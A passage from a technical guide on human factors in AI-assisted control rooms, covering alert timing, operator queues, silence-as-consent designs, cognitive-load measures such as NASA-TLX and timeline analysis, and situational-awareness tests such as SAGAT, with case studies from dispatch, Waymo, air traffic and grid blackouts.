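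Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, or 22 seconds after it would have appeared in the group where it was hidden. The software detected these arrests before the dispatchers did, but showing them the alert hardly sped up recognition.

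About 82% of the alerts were false, more than four for every true one, so the dispatchers had reason to be cautious and keep questioning the caller. Over the whole period, however, the software detected 85% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that obeying every alert would have caught 54 more arrests and increased ambulance dispatches by 2.7%. That increase might be acceptable for a medical service, but four unnecessary shutdowns for every real fault would probably be unacceptable in a chemical plant.

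The trial does not rule out a small benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a ten-point improvement, which was impossible once the unaided group reached 90.5%. There is little other evidence. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2024), a review of research on how dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest, found only one randomised trial.

If the AI detects a fault a minute earlier, operators have an extra minute to respond. They will finish responding earlier only if they trust the alert enough to act on it or can check it quickly. The team should therefore measure both when the software raises the alert and when operators finish acting.

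### When one person answers many requests

A time budget usually assumes that the operator is free when the alert arrives. If one person handles requests from many machines or several AI tools, each request may have to wait.

In the simplest queue model, requests arrive at random and one person deals with them in order, taking a variable amount of time over each. The mean wait is s × u/(1 − u), where s is the mean time per request and u is the share of time the person is busy. This is because, on average, there are u/(1 − u) requests ahead of a new one, counting the one in progress, and each takes an average of s.

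If a request takes one minute on average, the mean wait is 1 minute when the person is busy 50% of the time, 4 minutes at 80% and 9 minutes at 90%. If the operator in the cooling example also answered such requests, the mean wait would use up the two-minute margin when the operator was busy 67% of the time. Even at 50%, about 18% of requests would wait longer than two minutes. An operator who looks underused may therefore have the spare capacity needed to keep waits short.

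The model also assumes that requests are independent. In an upset, a single cause can produce many requests at once, as happened with Waymo's robotaxis during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

Waymo's cars drive themselves but can send requests for advice to remote staff. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. They answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously, so their work is narrower than a control-room operator's, but requests build up in the same way.

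The power cut disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that signals began to fail at about noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the category for cars that cannot proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove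 on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total does not show how many answers came late.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services and that an ambulance lost 40 minutes. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, emergency dispatchers trying to get the cars moved made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and in at least one case emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold.

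Some stalled robotaxis also blocked others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. In that case, answering requests in order of arrival would be the wrong policy, and adding staff would not fully solve the problem.

Nobody outside the company can work out how busy the remote staff were. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven makers of self-driving vehicles answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often staff intervene. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars.

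Waymo's remedies mostly reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and said it was now adapting them to its current scale. With fewer confirmations, the cars make more of these decisions without a person, so the company has to be confident in those decisions.

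A car that waits for an answer at an intersection blocks traffic, even though waiting was meant to be the cautious choice. A team designing a control room can check whether waiting causes similar problems there by simulating a fault that makes the AI uncertain about many items at once. The team may be able to combine the requests so that the operator can settle them with one decision. It also has to choose what the software does while it waits, and make sure that this stays safe for longer than the longest time a request is likely to spend in the queue.

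### What silence should mean

Some designs give the operator a fixed period to object before the software acts. AWARE, a European research project, is developing an AI assistant for air traffic controllers that checks for conflicts up to 15 minutes ahead and suggests how to resolve them. The part that deals with conflicts follows fixed rules, while other parts use AI.

*Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes two modes for an AI assistant. In advisory mode, the controller uses the assistant's suggestion as an aid and remains responsible for every decision. In execution mode, the assistant informs the controller for a set period, initially 30 seconds, and then carries out the manoeuvre itself.

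The paper does not make clear what happens in execution mode if the controller does not respond. It describes the assistant as acting autonomously after the period ends, so a lack of response would count as acceptance. But it also describes the controller as accepting or rejecting the proposal, with the assistant acting if the controller accepts, so a lack of response would block the manoeuvre. In tests at the Malmö control centre in November 2025, controllers left-clicked to accept and right-clicked to cancel, which is consistent with either reading.

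The software also treats a solution as valid for 30 seconds. It tests each manoeuvre with an immediate start, a 15-second delay and a 30-second delay, and counts it as conflict-free only if all three versions are. It recalculates after 30 seconds. These tests establish how long a solution can wait, but not how long a controller needs to judge it. If the assistant waited the full 30 seconds for an objection, the aircraft would start its manoeuvre after the tested period, so the software would have to check the solution again before sending it.

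Figures from another European project, HYPERSOLVER, give a rough idea of the time a controller needs. *Conflict Detection and Resolution Considering Human–Machine and Air–Ground Interaction*, by Chen, Ren and colleagues, uses values from earlier research of 2.31 seconds on average to decide and 9.9 seconds to communicate an instruction. A free controller could deal with one suggestion in about 12 seconds. Three suggestions arriving together would take about 37 seconds, and the third would expire. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the decision time comes from a study of controllers' reaction times, and judging an unfamiliar solution is likely to take longer.

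Chen and colleagues also simulated what happens when software ignores the time a controller needs to act. Their model sector had up to 160 flights an hour, and the simulated controller could do only one thing at a time. At the highest traffic level, the success rate in resolving conflicts was up to 24.3% lower when the software allowed for this time and its variability than when it assumed instant action. The rate with instant action was higher partly because it included solutions that no controller could have delivered in time. With the delays included, the method still resolved every conflict at 60 flights an hour, which the researchers describe as twice the highest traffic observed in practice.

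An operator may stay silent because they agree with the proposal, have not seen it or are talking to another aircraft. Unless the software can distinguish these cases, the team has to choose a default response to silence by comparing the harm from a wrong action with the harm from no action. Treating silence as consent makes most sense when waiting is dangerous and the action is easy to undo. If the action is hard to undo and the process will stay safe for a while, the software should not act without a reply. It must then take another step, such as alerting a colleague, because the original problem remains.

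The nine controllers interviewed after the AWARE tests mostly preferred an assistant that left the final decision to them. They saw execution mode as a safety net for moments when they lacked the time or awareness to resolve a conflict themselves, to be used shortly before the existing short-term collision warning. Treating silence as consent would be easier to justify in those moments, since the alternative might be that nobody acts. But the time allowed for a response would have to be short. In the conflict that Pérez-Castán and colleagues work through, the aircraft were two minutes from their closest point, and a 30-second wait would take a quarter of that time.

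Under the AWARE concept, responsibility formally stays with the controller, who is supposed to be fully aware of what the assistant is about to do. But a controller who was on the radio throughout the 30 seconds was not aware of it, which makes responsibility harder to settle. The team can test whether operators have time to object by presenting wrong proposals while they are busy and counting how many they reject in time. If operators miss many, the design should not rely on their right to object as a safeguard.

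### Disturbances too fast for people

Some events leave operators no time to respond. The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to carry out the official investigation. ENTSO-E's web page *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first of its kind and attributes it to many interacting factors, but does not mention AI.

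The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence to the second. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts around Granada disconnected. The grid lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across several provinces a second later. These generators had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that affects voltage but does no useful work. Each loss pushed the voltage higher, which made more generators disconnect. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, 24 seconds after the first major loss.

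Spain had shunt reactors that could have helped. These large coils absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage, but operators switched them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching is slow. Better advice would not have changed this, since even an operator who knew exactly what to do could hardly have noticed the problem, checked the advice and finished the switching in 24 seconds.

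When operators cannot realistically respond in time, automation has to handle the final stage within limits that people set beforehand. According to Enlit World, the panel's recommendations cover automatic activation of reactive power equipment. The automation also has to suit the disturbance. Automatic defence plans in Spain and Portugal activated and disconnected customers, but they could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

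Operators still have work to do, but they have to do it earlier. The first significant voltage variations began at about 10:30, two hours before the collapse. In that time, operators can keep more equipment in reserve, change how power flows or check that the automatic controls are ready. AI support could forecast how much margin is left before generators start to disconnect.

However, the right action was not obvious that morning. Power oscillations had lowered the voltage at times, so operators had to disconnect shunt reactors. The measures that calmed the oscillations then raised the voltage, although it stayed within the permitted range. Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, left little margin before generators would disconnect, so an alarm set at that limit would have come too late to be much use. The panel also recommended alarm settings that account for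 rapid voltage changes.

For each fast fault, the team therefore needs to find the last decision that people can realistically make. On a grid, that may be whether to keep a reserve of voltage control for the next hour. The team then applies the same time test to that decision, counting the time available from the first sign that the reserve is shrinking.

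## Estimating and measuring cognitive load

A time budget covers a single response, from alert to action. During that response, the operator may also be on the telephone, watching a second fault develop and reading the AI's latest output. Whether the operator can do all of this in the time available depends on cognitive load. A design team can estimate that load on paper before building anything, then measure it on a simulator.

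### Why some tasks clash more than others

An operator can listen to a field worker on the radio while watching a pressure trend, but can hardly read two pages of text at once. According to multiple resource theory, this is because people have several partly separate mental capacities, so two tasks interfere most when they use the same ones.

Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, distinguishes mental capacities in four ways. Perceiving and thinking use different capacities from choosing and carrying out a response. Processing spatial material, such as a map of the grid, uses different capacities from processing words, and hearing uses different ones from seeing. Within seeing, the sharp central vision used for reading is separate from the wider vision used to sense movement and orientation.

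A simple version of the model gives any pair of tasks a score from 0 to 8. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair then gets one more point for each of the four distinctions that puts both tasks in the same category.

Suppose an operator is working through a difficult alarm list when the AI offers easy advice. The two tasks together get 3 points for difficulty. If the advice appears as text, it competes with the list on all four distinctions, for a total of 7. If the AI speaks the advice, the operator still has to understand it while reading the list but no longer has to look at it, so the total is 5.

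Designers can use such scores to rank designs, but not to tell whether a score of 5 is acceptable. Spoken advice could also do badly in a real control room, where it might compete with telephones, radio and colleagues. The team should score the advice against each task it is likely to interrupt.

Wickens describes a test of a similar model in a driving simulator, where drivers did a second task while driving on roads of varying difficulty. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in how much the second task harmed their responses to hazards, but it predicted lane-keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected their lane-keeping at the expense of other tasks. Operators may also protect some tasks in this way, so the team needs to find out which others suffer.

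### When there is too little to do

Spare capacity helps only if the operator is paying attention. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a clock hand for rare double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour.

*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* found that more automation reduced production-line operators' cognitive load but also made them less able to respond quickly and accurately to unusual situations. The design with the lowest load in normal operation may therefore be the wrong choice.

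Having little to do is also different from resting: in NASA's air traffic simulation, watching for conflicts added to controllers' workload ratings.

There is no agreed minimum cognitive load, but the team can look for underload by introducing the same fault early in one simulator run and after a long quiet period in another. If operators respond more slowly or less accurately after the quiet period, they may need more to do during such periods, for example regular checks that keep them familiar with the process.

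### Estimating load before anything is built

Timeline analysis places the tasks in a scenario on a timeline and divides the time they require by the time available. Aircraft makers have long used it to compare cockpit designs. *Timeline Analysis Program (TLA-1)* (Miller, 1976) describes an early computer version that Boeing produced for NASA.

In the invented example below, an operator has ten minutes to deal with a fault in a chemical plant. The AI reduces the time spent reading alarms by three minutes, but the operator needs one minute to check its work.

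| Task | Without AI (minutes) | With AI, unchecked (minutes) | With AI, checked (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading alarms | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Finding the cause | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Calling field workers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adjusting the controls | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recording the event | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking the AI | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **8** | **9** |
| **Load in a 10-minute window** | **110%** | **80%** | **90%** |

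At 110% load, the operator has to postpone, drop or rush some tasks. The AI appears to reduce the load to 80%, but it is really 90% because the operator has to check the AI's output. If checking took three minutes, the AI would save no time.

A ten-minute average can also hide a peak. If six of the nine minutes of work fall in the first five minutes, the load is 120% in that half and 60% in the other. Analysts therefore calculate the load over short intervals and check which tasks operators can reschedule. Operators can usually record the event later, but they may have to call field workers first.

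The calculation so far assumes that the operator does one thing at a time. A more detailed version gives separate totals for the eyes, the hands, hearing, speech and thought. In the example, the two minutes of calls mainly need hearing and speech, so an operator who could do other work during them would need only seven minutes. But the calls also take thought, so the real load is probably between 70% and 90%.

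Thinking is the hardest part of a task to time. Boeing's engineers noticed that pilots paused between looking at a display and acting, and that the pause took up a roughly constant share of the task time, so they used this share to estimate thinking time. There is little reason to expect a constant share when operators check an AI's diagnosis, since a clear case might take seconds and a doubtful one several minutes. The team has to time these checks with a prototype, using both easy and difficult cases.

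### How firm the 80% limit is

Designers often treat a load above about 80% as too high. This limit goes back at least to Boeing's cockpit work. The company's engineers had seen pilots start to drop tasks at about that level, possibly because they needed time to switch between tasks. The engineers set the limit at 80% but let analysts change it.

Boeing also found that its timelines predicted flight-test data for the 757 and 767 with more than 90% accuracy. This is good evidence that analysts can predict what a crew will do and when, at least in a well-understood cockpit, but it does not confirm that 80% is the right limit.

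Other results suggest a lower limit. In air traffic control simulations, delays grew rapidly once controllers were busy 65% to 75% of the time. People whose task was to redirect cruise missiles performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The queue model for requests to an operator has no sharp limit.

According to Wickens, the lack of a single scale on which to mark such a limit is an unsolved problem. Two operators may both be busy 80% of the time, one with routine entries and the other with an unfamiliar fault. The 80% limit is therefore a rule of thumb. A cautious team could test any period above 70% on a simulator, and redesign any period above 100% without testing it first.

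### Asking operators how hard they worked

Once operators can use a prototype, the easiest way to measure their cognitive load is to ask them. The NASA-TLX questionnaire has six scales, usually scored from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high rating means the operator thinks the task went badly.

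The simpler way to score the questionnaire is to average the six ratings. In the original method, the operator also compares the scales in pairs and chooses which of the two contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times the operator chooses a scale becomes its weight. An invented set of answers shows how much this can matter:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
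|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **300** | **15** | **980** |

The unweighted score is 300/6 = 50, and the weighted score is 980/15, or about 65. A weighted score from one trial is therefore not comparable with an unweighted score from another. The unweighted version is quicker and usually good enough for comparing two designs, as long as the team also looks at the six ratings separately.

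An average workload score can hide a higher score on one of its components. *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) compares three experiments in simulated nuclear control rooms, carried out as part of a project for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Thirty expert operators who used conventional panels had an average NASA-TLX score of only 28. Their mental demand averaged 45, but low ratings for physical demand and frustration pulled the overall score down.

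The same operators also used the Multiple Resource Questionnaire to rate how much the task used particular mental processes. Their ratings averaged 77 for focusing attention on locations and 74 for judging positions. Anyone who saw only the overall NASA-TLX score might have concluded that the operators could easily handle another diagram. Lin and colleagues consider NASA-TLX adequate for detecting substantial overload but limited for evaluating complex systems.

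In the third experiment, 44 students worked alone with computerised procedures and one of two levels of automation. At the lower level, the software needed their approval before acting, while at the higher level it acted unless they overruled it within a set time. The researchers expected the higher level to reduce the load, but average NASA-TLX scores were 25 at the higher level and 22 at the lower, and the researchers judged the effect of automation level to be minimal. Perhaps the higher level did not reduce the load because the students still had to watch what the software was about to do.

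NASA-TLX has other weaknesses. Operators fill it in after a run, when they may remember the worst moment or the ending better than the rest. People also use the scales differently, so comparing two designs is more reliable when the same operators rate both than when a different group rates each. NASA-TLX also has no threshold score at which work becomes unsafe.

To track when the load changes during the run, a single-question prompt can ask the operator every few minutes to rate the current workload, for example by pressing a button from 1 to 5. Answering takes a second or two, but the rating does not show what caused the load, and a very busy operator may answer late or not at all. The team should record missed prompts and the time taken to answer, because ignoring late or missing answers would make the busiest periods look easier than they were.

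### Measuring spare capacity with a second task

A secondary task measures how much spare capacity the main task leaves. In one standard version, a small motor on the arm or shoulder vibrates every three to five seconds, and the person responds by pressing a button attached to a finger. Slower or missed responses suggest that the main task is using more capacity.

Vibration suits control rooms because it does not compete directly for the operator's eyes or ears. But the response button can get in the way of typing, and responding takes some mental capacity. Operators may also give the button too much attention, which harms the main task, or ignore it in an emergency. The team therefore has to tell them which task comes first and record how well they do both. This kind of measurement should be done on a simulator, because an artificial distraction could cause harm in a live control room.

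A less artificial option is to use real, low-priority work, such as answering a colleague's routine questions. Delayed answers show when operators have little capacity to spare. These requests come less often than vibrations, so they give a coarser measure of load and may miss short peaks.

### A study at seven-screen desks

Most workload experiments use simplified tasks. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues, 2022) instead studied three operators at the Australian Energy Market Operator's control room in Brisbane. One had less than a year's experience, another 15 years and the third nearly 30. Each desk had seven screens, and a video link connected the room to a second control room near Sydney.

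Over four days, the researchers recorded two operators at a time, first in training exercises and then during live shifts. After each session, the operators used the Workload Profile to rate, from 0 to 100, eight kinds of demand, including visual processing, spatial processing and speech. They rated each phase of the exercises separately. One operator in each session wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers also recorded heart signals, video and sound.

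The same event could affect two operators in opposite ways. In a simulated cyberattack, a power company's stations sent false data. After the operators discovered the attack, the newest operator's average workload rating fell from 71 to 15, while that of a colleague with 15 years' experience, who had taken charge of the response, rose from 59 to 81. An average for the pair would have fallen from 65 to 48, hiding the large increase in the experienced operator's workload.

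Load also changed sharply within a session. An exercise about bushfires in Tasmania began with routine work, which the experienced operator rated at 31. The rating rose to 80 when reports of fire came in and to 100 when the first power line failed. It stayed there throughout the second half, and the operator wrote that there was too much work to complete every task.

Live work was sometimes hard too. The operator with nearly 30 years' experience rated two shift handovers at 83 and 84, compared with 69 and 65 for normal work in the afternoons. The newest operator rated the first handover after several days off at 90 and the next day's at 50. A team that recorded only quiet afternoons would miss the effort of catching up at the start of a shift.

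Even the routine part of an exercise could be misleading. The newest operator rated the routine phase before the cyberattack at 71, but the routine phases of the two other exercises at 7 and 10. The researchers suspect that the operators were already looking for something wrong. A team that uses the start of a simulator run to measure normal load should check the result against live work.

The eye-tracking data helped explain where some of the effort went. During live work in the afternoons, the operator who wore the glasses looked at one screen for about half the time. In the bushfire exercise, the experienced operator spent about 40% of one period looking at a screen that showed a procedure, but repeatedly looked away to find information and carry out the steps elsewhere. The procedures were text documents, which operators had to find among hundreds of others. One important application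 was slow, had small text and had no confirmation step, so operators had to take extra care when entering data.

Afzal and colleagues recommend screen layouts that operators can load for a particular task, and links between applications that operators use together. They also propose turning procedures into shared, interactive documents that show both control rooms who has done what. Operators spent much of their conversation describing their own actions, so the researchers suggest letting them see a colleague's screen or pointer. Their recommendations for alarms include marking the affected equipment on the network diagram.

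The study did not test these changes or evaluate AI support, and three people are too few to separate the effects of experience and role. Its results are still relevant to where AI advice should appear. An assistant in a separate window adds another place to look, while advice beside the affected line on the diagram might avoid some of the searching. The team can test both positions with the same advice and count how often operators look back and forth.

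### Why ratings and measurements disagree

An operator may report the same workload with two designs but have less spare capacity with one of them. An experiment published in November 2026 found such a mismatch among computer science students reading program code with an AI assistant, but it did not test control-room operators.

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) gave 20 students six pieces of code to read. For three of the pieces, the students could ask Google's Gemini for help on a second screen. They then answered four questions about each piece without the AI. They responded to vibrations while reading and answering, and filled in NASA-TLX after each set of questions.

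The students took 11.2% longer to respond to the vibrations when doing the tasks with AI. This figure excludes periods when they were typing, because typing can interfere with pressing the button. Neither NASA-TLX scores nor quiz results differed significantly, with quiz results averaging 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without.

White and colleagues think the AI gave students a second task. Besides reading the code, they had to ask questions, read the answers and decide whether to believe them. The difference was largest during reading, at 12.7%, but was still 6.9% during the quiz, when the AI was no longer available. The researchers suggest that some students had built a weaker understanding of the code and then had to work harder without help. About a quarter said they relied on the AI's explanations instead of reading the code.

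The experiment does not prove that the students were unaware of the extra load. The analysis included 8,048 responses to vibrations but at most 120 questionnaires, so the vibration test was more likely to detect a small difference. The students also filled in the questionnaire after the quiz, which they always took without the AI, so they may have remembered the reading less clearly. Quiz scores were so high that they provided little evidence of whether the extra effort was useful. White and colleagues accept that a higher load can reflect deeper engagement.

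The effect would probably differ in size in a control room. These students were fairly inexperienced, and the AI ran in a separate browser window, whereas operators might use a built-in tool that they know well. Operators would still have the extra job of checking the AI, though.

Measures can also disagree because people change how they work. *Crew workload strategies in advanced cockpits* argues that people manage their time and effort to keep both performance and workload at an acceptable level. For example, a busy operator might stop checking trends and report only a moderate load. Good results on the main task would not reveal the problem, because the neglected trends might not matter until the next fault.

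In the Australian study, the measures disagreed in the opposite direction. At one point in the bushfire exercise, the newest operator's workload rating fell from 45 to 10 while heart signals suggested rising stress. The operator was mostly watching others deal with a worsening situation, so both results could be correct. Pupil size and brain signals can also change with load, but none of these signals measures only load.

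When measures disagree, the team should compare them minute by minute with a recording of what the operator did. If the ratings stay the same but responses to a secondary task slow down whenever AI advice appears, the advice is probably taking up mental capacity. The team can then shorten it, move it or make it easier to check, and repeat the run.

### Choosing a measure

The costs in this table are rough judgments for a team that already has a task list and access to a simulator.

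| Question to answer | Measure | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tasks fit into the time available? | Timeline analysis | Low | Counts minutes of work but not how difficult they are |
| Which tasks will clash? | Multiple resource score | Low | Ranks designs but sets no limit |
| Which design feels more demanding? | NASA-TLX after each run | Low | Relies on memory, and the average can hide a high rating |
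| What kind of demand is high? | Workload Profile or Multiple Resource Questionnaire | Low to moderate | Operators have to judge their own mental processes |
| When does the load peak? | One-question rating during the run | Low | Busy operators may not answer |
| How much capacity is left? | Secondary task, such as responding to vibrations | Moderate | Takes up some capacity itself |
| Where does searching take effort? | Eye tracking | High | Shows where operators look but not what they understand |

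A timeline, NASA-TLX and a secondary task would cover most of these questions in a first comparison of work with and without AI. The same operators should do both versions, in varied order and with different but equally difficult faults, so that practice does not favour whichever version comes second. Some of the AI's advice should again be wrong, so that the trial includes the extra work of diagnosing a fault after rejecting the advice.

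## Testing whether the operator still understands the situation

An operator can have a low cognitive load and still not understand what the plant is doing. The students tested by Qing and colleagues, for example, reported the lowest load with the version of the emergency procedures that left them knowing least about the plant. Situational awareness therefore needs to be tested separately from cognitive load.

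### Three levels of awareness

In 1995, the human factors engineer Mica Endsley published the most widely used model of situational awareness. It has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. When a cooling pump fails, perception means noticing that the coolant flow is low. Comprehension means realising that the pump has stopped and caused the high pressure in a vessel downstream. Projection means foreseeing that the vessel will reach its pressure limit in about ten minutes unless someone starts the spare pump.

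A mistake at one level usually carries over to the next, because nobody can interpret a reading they have not seen. Comprehension also guides perception. For example, an operator who suspects the pump will check the flow reading first.

Endsley separates awareness from the decision that follows it. An operator may understand a fault well and choose a poor remedy, or misunderstand it and choose a good one by luck or because the software recommended it. Good performance is therefore weak evidence of good awareness when an AI recommends the remedy.

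### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio left about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without electricity. According to the 2004 final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a power company in northern Ohio, stopped working at about 2:14 p.m. The operators got no warning that it had failed. They relied on alarms to learn of every line failure, so the lack of alarms suggested that the grid was healthy.

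Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss put more load on the remaining lines, but no alarm sounded. Staff at neighbouring organisations telephoned to ask about lines that seemed to have failed, and FirstEnergy's operators checked these reports against their own out-of-date picture of the grid. The company's computer staff knew that the servers running the alarm software had failed and restarted them at 3:08 p.m., but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

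The operators did not report a problem with their computers until about 3:42 p.m. Another major line disconnected just before 4:06 p.m., and the failure spread across the region within minutes. The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line disconnected could have prevented the wider blackout.

The operators did not perceive that the lines had failed, so they misunderstood the telephone calls and did not foresee the overload. They also did not know that their software had stopped working. No AI was involved, but an AI that stopped sending alerts could leave operators equally unaware. A test of awareness should therefore include questions about the software as well as the plant.

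### Objections to the concept

The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that "loss of situational awareness" can become a circular explanation. Investigators might say that operators acted wrongly because they had lost awareness, and then cite the wrong action as proof of the loss. The term explains something only if investigators can name the facts that the operators lacked. In Ohio, they could do this using computer logs and telephone recordings. Even with such records, investigators know how the event ended, so they can easily pick out facts that did not stand out at the time.

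Neville Stanton and colleagues argue that awareness is distributed across people and equipment rather than held in one person's head, and that no single person or device needs the whole picture. The Ohio case fits this view well. The computer staff knew about the servers and the neighbouring organisations knew about the lines, but the people who could act on this knowledge did not receive it in a form they believed.

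Dan Chiappe and colleagues add that skilled operators keep few details in memory because they know where to find them. An operator who cannot recall a pressure but can read it off a screen in two seconds can still be considered aware of it.

Endsley replied in 2015 that many critics had misread the model, for example by treating its levels as a fixed sequence of steps. The dispute matters to a design team mainly because it affects which questions to ask operators and whether they may look at their screens while answering. The team can avoid the circular explanation by deciding before a trial which facts the operator needs, then testing knowledge of those facts separately from performance.

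### Three ways to measure it

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what operators know without looking at their screens. The researcher freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict and blanks the screens. The operator answers a few factual questions, and the simulation resumes. The researcher then compares the answers with the simulator's record and calculates the percentage correct.

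The team has to decide beforehand what counts as correct, for example a pressure estimate within 5% of the true value. It also has to allow for guessing, since someone who guesses on questions with three options will get about a third of them right. Separate scores for each level of situational awareness are more useful than one total, which could hide that operators read every value correctly but predicted nothing.

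SAGAT's main weakness is that it depends on memory, so it can underrate operators who sensibly rely on the screen for details instead of memorising them. It also requires freezing the task, which interrupts the work and is impossible in a live plant.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the screens stay visible. The researcher first asks whether the operator is ready for a question, and the time until the operator says yes gives a rough measure of workload. The researcher then asks the question and times the answer. A correct answer after three seconds suggests that the operator knew the fact or where to find it, while one after twelve seconds suggests that the operator had to search for it.

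SPAM fits the view that skilled operators rely on their displays, but its questions add work when the operator is busiest. If the operator waits until the rush is over to answer, the researcher learns little about awareness during the rush. A question can also draw the operator's attention to a forgotten reading.

SART (Situation Awareness Rating Technique) is a questionnaire that people fill in after a run. They rate ten items, usually from 1 to 7, in three groups:

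- **Demand:** how unstable, variable and complex the situation was.
- **Supply:** how alert the person was, how much they concentrated, how they divided their attention and how much mental capacity they had to spare.
- **Understanding:** how much information they had, how good it was and how familiar the situation was.

The researcher adds up the ratings in each group and calculates

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

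If an operator's ratings total 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 14 for supply, the operator's score is 15 − (12 − 14) = 17. Scores can range from −14 to 46.

The formula mixes awareness with attention and workload. If the operator's understanding fell from 15 to 11 but the supply of attention rose from 14 to 18, the score would still be 17. An easier task also raises the score, even if understanding stays the same. The team should therefore look at the three totals separately.

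A more basic problem is that people cannot rate their knowledge of things they have missed. FirstEnergy's operators might have rated themselves well at 3:30 p.m., when three questions to a colleague or one look at the right screen could have shown them they were wrong. SART is better seen as a measure of how well people think they understand the situation. It is still useful alongside a factual test, because an operator who is confident and wrong is less likely to ask for help than one who knows something is unclear.

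### Sample questions

The questions below are for an invented example of a simulated pump failure in a chemical plant. The AI has diagnosed the fault and is waiting for permission to start the spare pump.

| What the question tests | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception of the plant | Is the coolant flow below, within or above its normal range? | Below |
| Comprehension of the plant | What is causing the high pressure in the vessel? | The cooling pump has stopped |
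| Projection for the plant | If nobody acts, will the vessel reach its pressure limit within ten minutes? | Yes |
| Perception of the AI | Is the AI starting the spare pump, waiting for permission or doing neither? | Waiting for permission |
| Comprehension of the AI | Which reading led the AI to its diagnosis? | The coolant flow |
| Projection for the AI | What will the AI do if nobody replies? | Repeat the request, but not start the pump |

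Both groups in a comparison should get the same questions about the plant. Only the group with AI can answer questions about the AI's advice, so the team should score those separately. Otherwise, the team may confuse knowledge of the advice with knowledge of the plant.

Some questions should cover equipment the AI has not mentioned. The team should also ask questions during runs without faults, so that operators do not take a question as a sign of a fault.

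### An AI adviser in a simulated formaldehyde plant

One of the few experiments to test AI advice, workload and situational awareness together used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Two papers from the same project report the comparison between people with and without the AI: *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) and *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024).

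The group without AI had 23 people, and the group with it had 25. Abbas and colleagues give the total as 47, although their two groups also add up to 48. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and they had no experience as control-room operators.

Each participant sat at three screens, which showed an overview of the plant, a diagram of whichever section they opened, and a support panel. The panel had a list of alarms, a trend graph and step-by-step procedures for the plant's 80 alarms. The AI group also had a box with the adviser's suggestions and could use these, the procedures or both. Other groups in the same project tested paper procedures and a different alarm list.

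After about an hour of training, everyone went through three faults in order of difficulty, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes:

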